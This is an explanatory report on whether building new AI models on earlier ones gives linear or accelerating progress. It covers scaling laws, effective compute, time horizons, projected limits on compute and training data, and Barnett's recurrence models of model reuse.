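# Building on earlier AI models: does reuse give linear or accelerating progress?

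## Background: what is reused, and what linear and accelerating growth mean

Model reuse means building a new AI model with the help of an older one. A developer can start from the older model's internal numbers, train the new model on text the older one wrote, or use the older one to help with the research for the new one. How much reuse matters depends on computing power and training data, whose growth has driven much of AI's improvement so far. If both stopped growing quickly, developers would still have the knowledge and abilities of their earlier models. Researchers disagree about how much further progress these could support, and whether that progress would be steady or accelerating. Some of the disagreement is about terms, since the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on which measure one plots.

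### How developers build a model

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer trains a model from scratch, the weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time.

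Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. A large run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

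In post-training, developers show the base model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. When a task has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, a computer can assign the rewards without a human judge. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says roughly that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge to real work.

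The standard measure of a base model is its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is one half, the error on this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. A probability of one tenth gives an error of 2.3, and a probability of one gives zero. Log-perplexity is the average error over a large body of text that the model did not see in training, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats log-perplexity as a measure of compression in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), because text that a model predicts well takes little space to store.

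Log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks. It also leaves out post-training. Jared Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. This omission matters because a growing share of recent improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

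### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated it with a rule of thumb that is still common. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training data, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

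The same paper made the scaling law famous. The team trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion weights, on datasets that ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss L falls as a power of the training compute C, provided that the model is the right size for the budget and there is enough data:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the data and on how the text is split into tokens. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by a roughly similar amount but takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

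This is a regularity in data, not a law of nature. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, and that returns diminish if either the model or the dataset stays fixed while the other grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, writes the law with an explicit minimum loss and treats the law as a local fit whose slope can vary between experimental settings.

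Besides using more compute, developers learn to do more with each operation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quantified this improvement for image recognition. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold. The paper multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in what it called effective compute.

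The research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency, and most of the field now uses this definition. Effective compute is therefore the compute that the old methods would have needed to match the new model. A developer who trains with ten times last year's compute, using methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. The efficiency gain is called software progress, and it includes better data as well as better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months.

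A single multiplier is a simplification, however, because it assumes that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Some methods save more in larger runs. Epoch AI reports an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of software progress depends on scale in this way, some of it would stop when training runs stopped growing.

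### What a new model can inherit

**Weights.** The developer copies an existing model's weights, the numbers fitted during training, and continues training from there. A company whose chatbot knows nothing of the past year's news can train it further on recent articles, which is far cheaper than repeating pretraining. But weights fitted to one arrangement of layers are of little use in a very different one, so the new model tends to keep the old model's architecture as well as its knowledge.

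**Outputs.** The developer trains the new model on what the old one produces. For instance, a developer can make a small model that runs on a phone by training it on a large model's answers to many customers' questions. The new model can have any design, but it has to relearn what the old one had learned. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), a report by Matthew Barnett, likewise distinguishes recycling a model's weights from recycling only the knowledge in them.

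**Research labour.** Engineers can use today's model to find bugs in the code that will train next year's model, or to run experiments and write up the results. The old model contributes a better method, a cleaner dataset or some weeks of saved research time, and no part of it needs to end up in the new model. Barnett's calculation omitted this route, though the report mentioned that coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot might already be contributing to AI research in a small way, and that this could change its conclusion.

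Weights and outputs carry forward work that has already been done. They are a finite stock, though it can be very large. Research labour affects the rate at which new work gets done. The distinction is not always sharp. An old model that writes practice problems for its successor is supplying outputs, but if it also invents a better way of choosing the problems, it is doing research.

### Three ways for effective compute to grow

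Suppose a model's score on a test is the base-10 logarithm of its effective compute, so it gains one point for every tenfold increase. This is the scaling law in its simplest form. Three developers start with one unit of effective compute and a score of zero, and all three reach ten units after a year. After that, the first developer adds nine units every year. The second multiplies its effective compute by ten every year. The third multiplies its effective compute by a factor that doubles each year, from 10 in the first year to 20 in the second, 40 in the third, and so on.

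| Year | Equal additions: effective compute | Score | Equal multiples: effective compute | Score | Rising multiples: effective compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.28 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 28 | 1.45 | 1,000 | 3 | 8,000 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 37 | 1.57 | 10,000 | 4 | 640,000 | 5.81 |
| 5 | 46 | 1.66 | 100,000 | 5 | 102,400,000 | 8.01 |

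With equal additions the score rises ever more slowly. The developer gains a full point in the first year and less than a tenth of a point in the fifth. It reaches a score of 2 in year 11 and a score of 3 in year 111. The gains shrink, even though nothing has gone wrong with its research or its chips, because the nine units it adds each year are a smaller and smaller fraction of what it already has. Nine units multiply the total by ten when the developer has one unit, but raise it by less than 1% when the developer has a thousand.

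When effective compute grows by the same multiple each year, the score rises in a straight line, by one point a year. The score depends on the logarithm of effective compute, which turns repeated multiplication into repeated addition. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in effective compute.

Only with rising multiples does the score accelerate, gaining 1.3 points in the second year and 2.2 in the fifth.

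Real growth may also fall between these cases, with a developer adding more effective compute each year than the year before while the yearly gain in score shrinks. For example, if effective compute grew 10-fold in the first year, 5-fold in the second and 2.5-fold in the third, it would go from 1 to 10, 50 and 125. The additions would rise from 9 to 40 to 75, but the yearly gain in score would fall from 1.0 to 0.7 to 0.4.

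Much of the dispute over reuse is about which of these cases it leads to. Barnett argues that recycled models contribute only additions. The opposing idea is a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces still better ones, so the multiple itself rises. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean a period of fast and accelerating software progress after AI has fully automated AI research. Research labour from AI does not guarantee such a period, because new ideas may get harder to find, and the extra labour might then only keep the multiple from falling.

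### How the debate uses the words

Much of the confusion comes from another measure, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%, for a stricter version).

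The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. On tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

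Now suppose that each point on the imaginary test quadruples a model's time horizon, starting from one hour. The developer with equal multiples goes from 1 hour to 4, 16, 64 and so on. This is exponential growth in hours, and METR calls a trend of this shape "exponential". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon, so the same trend becomes a straight line and counts as linear, a constant rate of progress. On that scale, an "exponential" curve would mean that the time horizon's growth rate is itself growing exponentially.

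The word "linear" is even less reliable. When Epoch AI writes that the best models have advanced "linearly" on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, it means that they gain equal numbers of points per year. In the worked example, this happens when compute grows by equal multiples. When Barnett calls the effect of recycling models linear, he means additions of compute, and in the worked example equal additions bring the score's growth almost to a halt. Because the same word can describe steady progress or near stagnation, it is safest to check each time whether the compute or the score is growing linearly.

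"Acceleration" has a similar problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses it for a steeper fall in log-perplexity over time. This standard is demanding because, under the scaling law, equal multiples produce slightly smaller drops each time (0.33, 0.29 and 0.26 in the example above), so even a straight downward line requires multiples that rise a little. But a line can become steeper once and then stay straight. If a developer's yearly multiple jumped once from 10 to 30 and stayed there, its score would go from gaining 1 point a year to gaining about 1.5, and would continue at that pace indefinitely. A feedback loop that kept strengthening would raise the multiple repeatedly. Soon after the first change of slope, a single jump and a strengthening loop can look exactly alike.

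## What a slowdown in compute and data would do to AI progress

Frontier developers' compute is still growing quickly as of late 2026, but several limits on compute and data are likely to start constraining them between 2027 and 2030.

### Where growth stands in late 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, a yearly growth factor (G) of about five. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. If training budgets levelled off, better chips alone would give a G of about 1.5.

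Evidence on individual training runs is now thin because companies disclose less about them. The largest known run that Epoch AI lists is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Figures for whole companies are better. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that computing power grew about fourfold a year and projects a similar rate for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

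Two signs of slower growth appear further down the supply chain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expects no data centre to have much more capacity than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which it expects growth to return to the trend.

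### The limits on compute

A developer that wants more compute has to wait for someone to build it, and larger orders take longer. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long these waits are in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025).

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
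| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand in steps, waiting to see what each step's models earn before paying for the next, so the delays accumulate. The delays would matter less if investors paid for a thousandfold expansion all at once. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this until about 2035.

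The forecast concerns a developer's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share. Companies can also build data centres much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's budget so far, since a tripling in 2026 is well above the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from.

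Financing has kept up too. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Investors have since lent nearly that much for it, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Most of the debt for chips is guaranteed by the chip company Broadcom, which would cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion and wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, although The Information has called capital the primary bottleneck, with a gigawatt of capacity costing as much as $50 billion. Anthropic's case may make borrowing look easier than it usually is, because the company's annualised revenue rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Lenders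 might be less generous to a developer whose sales had stopped growing so quickly.

The supply of chips looks like a harder limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Their combined share was probably 15–20% at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep the total growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Progress would not stop if spending levelled off, since constant spending still adds chips every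 year.

Growth in the length of training runs may end sooner. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, a G of 5 would fall to about 3.6 unless developers added chips faster.

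### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimated when the financial limit would arrive by comparing successive training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The system planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026 was to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips and about 160 times the computing power, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. Training runs also lengthen 1.4-fold a year, and multiplying the two rates gives a figure very close to Epoch AI's fivefold.

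Cheaper computing increased computing power about 1.4-fold a year, and larger budgets supplied the rest of the growth. On this trend, a training system costs around $25 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 one out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. It would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

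Most commenters accepted that there would be a slowdown but disputed its size. Some noted that chip prices include Nvidia's large profit margin, which would shrink if investment slowed. Nesov answered that this would be a one-time saving of at most about 60% of a system's cost, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter used chip production instead of budgets to estimate growth, and got about 1.56-fold a year. Allowing for AI companies gradually getting richer, Nesov found this reasonable and moved the second 2,000-fold increase to about 2045. In a further reply, a commenter argued that the slowdown could be larger, because chips improve through their makers' heavy spending on research, which would stall along with sales.

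One commenter expected a compute slowdown in 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, because developers take years to learn to use the compute they already have. The same commenter guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous rate.

The long slowdown Nesov describes depends on two conditions, and both look less likely than they did in 2025. One is that AI earns no more than an ordinary technology business. Nesov put the revenue of a product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world at about $100 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion is still below that, but it had grown fivefold in five months.

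The other condition is that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks disappoints. Nesov cited experiments by Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt. But when the base models and the trained models were both given enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the benchmark, the base models solved more problems. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. If so, there was a lot of room to improve those abilities. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

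Compute could also keep growing while its returns diminish. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* considers what follows if this has already happened, and cites as one sign the cool reception of GPT-4.5, which used nearly ten times the compute of GPT-4. A reply to it points out that users were comparing GPT-4.5 with newer models, some of which probably had about a third of its compute. The systems expected for 2028 to 2030 would allow 120 to 250 times the compute of GPT-4.5, and users' reaction to a threefold increase is weak evidence about the effect of an increase that large.

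### Pretraining when text is scarce

More compute is less useful without more text. When a model uses all its weights on every token, the most efficient training run uses roughly 20 to 40 tokens per weight. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, which saves compute but needs more data. Nesov estimates that a model using one in 32 of its weights may need 240 tokens per active weight.

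A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about what the Abilene system could do, would then train 1.7 trillion active weights on 400 trillion tokens, at six operations per active weight per token. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it low-quality text. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, two large models released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

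Developers can partly make up for a shortage of new text by training on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) tested how far this works. As Nesov summarises the results, training on a dataset about five times was nearly as good as training once on five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes remained somewhat useful. At the most efficient ratio of data to weights, the loss kept falling for up to 60 passes. Quality could matter more than novelty, since two passes through the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia gave a better model than one pass through the whole.

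These experiments used less than a trillion tokens. One commenter suspected that repetition would help less with today's datasets, which already contain much redundant information. For example, ten thousand descriptions of churches may teach a model little more about buildings than a few hundred would. Nesov replied that scaling laws already reflect this redundancy, since they measure how much additional text of the same kind improves a model. The commenter's narrower claim, that larger datasets might be usefully repeated fewer times, would be easy to test, but the 2023 experiments do not settle it.

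Five passes through 40 trillion tokens would supply 200 trillion, half of what the sparse model of 2026 would need. A model that used one weight in eight would need about 280 trillion, or six passes through 46 trillion. For the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run that Nesov projects for 2028 or 2029, the sparser design would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes through 100 trillion. By this estimate, text is already in short supply for the sparsest models and becomes a serious constraint on the largest runs by about 2028. Developers can ease this limit by choosing less sparse designs, training on video or having existing models write new training data.

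### How much slower progress would be

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect of slower compute growth with a model of two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is the unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced for research in general, describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and λ sets how much additional experiments speed up progress. Because β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of A takes more experimental compute than the last.

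If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. At that rate, the growth in experiments exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If A grew any faster, the difficulty would increase faster than the experiments could offset, and A's growth would slow back to that rate. Algorithmic progress and effective compute as a whole therefore both depend on compute growth.

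To find F, Whitfill and colleagues used the fact that compute and time horizons had both grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Within the model this implies a power law: each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, the result is

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both γ and λ/β are constants, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

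Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles about every seven months, which matches the trend up to 2025. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, to twofold a year, the time horizon would take almost 14 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models within each family differ in size and training compute but share the same algorithms. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give straight lines with the same slope. A single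 slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points when they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own intercept.

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. After an adjustment for this, the shared slope accounted for 94.9%, and a curve that bends downward accounted for 97.2%. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the test as decisive, and its result would also fit any other theory in which γ is constant.

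The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slow down. On this forecast, models reach 50% reliability on tasks that take a human one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that level later, so more of the progress has to happen during the slowdown. If the downward-bending curve is the right one, the delays are longer still, and 50% reliability on one-week tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

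The forecast excludes a software intelligence explosion by assumption, because only compute drives algorithmic progress in the main model. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would change nothing. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of researchers still grows at a fixed rate, however capable the models become. Neither version allows for AI systems doing a growing share of the research, which would make research labour grow along with the time horizon.

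### The forecast and the results of 2026

In the first year of results, progress has been faster than the trend behind the forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models could by then complete tasks of about a work week, and time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

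ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that systematic errors in the human completion times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation.

A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. With the multiplier of 0.89, compute would have had to grow more than 13-fold a year to produce that, but it grew four- or fivefold, so something other than total compute must have contributed. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. In that case, the departure from the model would be temporary. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead attributes the faster pace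 to AI labour roughly doubling the speed of research, which would contradict the assumption that compute is the only input.

Either way, the 2033 forecast for one-month tasks at 50% reliability now looks much too late. A work month is a little over four work weeks, so getting there from a one-week horizon takes about two more doublings. That would take until mid-2027 at the current pace. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take only until early 2028, about when OpenAI's projected compute growth starts to slow. The 80% forecast is less likely to be too late, because the time horizon at 80% reliability is shorter and more of its growth would come after 2028. The central claim, that growth in time horizons would slow in proportion to growth in compute, remains untested because compute growth at the frontier has not yet slowed.

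## The argument that reuse adds up only linearly

In the 2023 report for Epoch AI, Barnett worked out how much a developer would gain by building every new model on the one before it. Barnett concluded that the gains add up over the years but remain small compared with growth in compute and improvements in algorithms.

The argument assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows by the same factor every year, and that algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on what the models can do. It also assumes that a developer trains one new model a year and reuses only the previous year's model, which already contains whatever it inherited from earlier ones. Finally, it assumes that reuse adds a fixed share, at most 100%, of the previous model's effective compute to what the new model gets from its own training.

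### Adding a share of the past

Barnett measures a model by its adjusted compute, which is the compute a developer would need to match it by training from scratch. If C(n) is the compute that the developer actually spends in year n and A(n) is the adjusted compute of the resulting model, then

A(n) = C(n) + αA(n−1)

C grows by a factor of G every year, and α is the carry-over rate. Suppose a developer trained a model from scratch with 100 units of compute last year and has 420 units this year. If α is 0.9, the new model is worth 420 + 0.9 × 100 = 510 units, so reuse has multiplied the developer's compute by 510/420, or about 1.21.

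A carry-over rate of 0.9 would fit early experiments on kickstarting, in which a new model begins by learning from an older model's outputs. In the best case, the new model needed 10% of the usual training steps to reach baseline performance. If relearning the whole of A(n−1) takes 0.1A(n−1), that leaves C(n) − 0.1A(n−1) for normal training. The total is C(n) − 0.1A(n−1) + A(n−1), which equals C(n) + 0.9A(n−1).

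The long-run advantage follows from dividing the recurrence by C(n). Let R(n) be the ratio A(n)/C(n). Because C(n−1) is C(n)/G,

R(n) = 1 + (α/G) × R(n−1)

As long as α is smaller than G, R approaches a fixed value at which R = 1 + (α/G)R. Solving for R gives

R = G / (G − α)

Barnett's main table assumes perfect reuse, so α is 1. The last two columns below apply the same formula to newer growth rates. Epoch AI published the compute and chip rates in November 2026. The software range is from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold a year.

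| What grows | Yearly growth, 2023 report | Largest advantage | Yearly growth, newer figures | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x | 1.3x | 5x | 1.25x |
| Chips per dollar, with fixed budgets | 1.3x | 4.1x | 1.49x | 3.0x |
| Training compute and software | 10.5x | 1.1x | 10–30x | 1.03–1.11x |
| Chips per dollar and software | 3.3x | 1.4x | 3.0–8.9x | 1.1–1.5x |

(For a growth rate of exactly 1.3 the formula gives 4.3. The printed 4.1 suggests that the rate was closer to 1.32 before rounding.)

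When compute grows quickly, reuse gives only a small advantage because the earlier runs used little compute compared with the latest one. At 4.2-fold annual growth, the latest run accounts for 76% of all the compute used for the series so far, so reusing all the earlier runs adds less than a third to it. The advantage also stops growing almost at once, reaching a factor of 1.24 with the second model and 1.30 with the third. From then on, A grows at the same rate as C, and the developer stays about ten weeks ahead of where it would be without reuse.

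Software progress shrinks the advantage further because it reduces the compute needed to redo old work. If methods become 2.5 times as efficient in a year, a developer can reproduce last year's 100-unit model with 40 units, so inheriting that model saves only 40 units. Barnett suggests accounting for this either by lowering α or by letting C stand for effective compute. The two lower rows of the table use the second method.

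### When old weights hold back new methods

Continuing to train the old weights avoids the cost of relearning but ties the developer to the old architecture. Barnett calls this model augmentation and gives it a separate recurrence:

A(n) = βP(n)C(n) + A(n−1)

P, the efficiency of the best available algorithms, starts at 1 and grows by a factor of g each year. A developer who trains from scratch with the newest methods gets P(n)C(n). One who reuses the old weights keeps all of A(n−1) but uses new compute at only a fraction β of the best efficiency.

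Barnett simulated this model and found that reuse was modestly helpful or harmful in almost all cases unless β was very close to 1 or the number of generations was small. Let H = G × g be the growth factor of effective compute. Solving the recurrence shows that the ratio between the reused model and one trained from scratch approaches βH/(H − 1), so reuse helps only if β is greater than 1 − 1/H.

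When effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year, reuse beats starting again only if β, the share of the newest methods' efficiency that the old architecture captures, exceeds 90%. At a β of 80%, the developer ends up 12% worse off than by starting again. If budgets are fixed and effective compute grows 3.3-fold a year, β needs to exceed only 70%, and a β of 80% leaves the developer 15% better off. Slower compute growth would therefore make it worthwhile to keep old weights that a developer with faster-growing compute would discard.

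Barnett's written account has losses compounding from year to year, a harsher outcome than in these equations, where the loss settles at a constant percentage. For losses to compound, the old architecture would have to fall further behind each year. If it could use only a twofold improvement each year while new architectures improved 2.5-fold, it would have a third of their efficiency after five years, and the developer would eventually have to start over. Barnett therefore expects developers to reuse weights for a few generations at most.

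### A laboratory with frozen compute

The case for reuse is strongest when growth stops. If a laboratory has the same compute every year and its algorithms no longer improve, its first model is worth one unit, and every later run adds one unit to the model it starts from.

If α is 1, the second model is worth two units, the third three and the tenth ten, which is the linear growth in the report's argument. With compute frozen, the next tenfold increase takes another 90 runs. At the old growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, the laboratory would have increased its compute tenfold every 1.6 years. Under the scaling law described earlier, each tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%.

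If any capability is lost during the handover, progress levels off instead of staying linear. With an α of 0.9, the tenth model is worth 6.5 units, and no later model can exceed 10. With an α of 0.5, the limit is 2, and the laboratory practically reaches it within five runs. Relearning what was lost takes (1 − α)A units of work each year, which grows with A. At 10 units and an α of 0.9, relearning what the last model could already do takes one unit, which is the laboratory's entire compute budget.

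A complete freeze is unlikely. If compute growth instead slowed from fivefold a year to the 1.49-fold that better chips alone would supply, adjusted compute with perfect reuse would grow 2.2-fold in the first year after the slowdown, 1.8-fold in the second, 1.7-fold in the third and 1.6-fold in the fourth, and growth would keep falling toward 1.49-fold. Reuse would spread the slowdown over several years but could not restore fivefold growth. The developer would eventually have 2.4 times as much adjusted compute as it would if its advantage from reuse had stayed at 1.25.

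Barnett also points out that if reuse worked well, it might become harder to train a leading model without access to the previous one. At fivefold growth the effect is small, because a newcomer needs only 25% more compute to make up for having no earlier model to reuse. In the frozen case with perfect reuse, a newcomer with the same chips as the incumbent would need ten years to match the incumbent's tenth model, and by then the incumbent would have its twentieth.

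### When reuse could compound

The report limits α to values between 0 and 1. The recurrence itself has no such limit, and the rest of this derivation extends it beyond anything in Barnett's report. On frozen compute, a constant α other than 1 gives

A(n) = (αⁿ − 1) / (α − 1)

If α is below 1, αⁿ shrinks towards zero and A levels off at 1/(1 − α). If α is above 1, αⁿ dominates and each model is eventually worth about α times the last, so growth is exponential even with a fixed number of chips. For growth to accelerate, α itself has to rise as the models improve. The table shows an example in which α starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in A.

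| Carry-over rate α | Shape of growth | 5th model | 10th model | 20th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Levels off at 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | Levels off at 10 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 1 | Linear | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | Exponential | 6.1 | 16 | 57 |
| Rising from 1 | Accelerating | 8.0 | 121 | 4.6 million |
| No reuse, compute growing 4.2x a year | Exponential | 311 | 407,000 | 700 billion |

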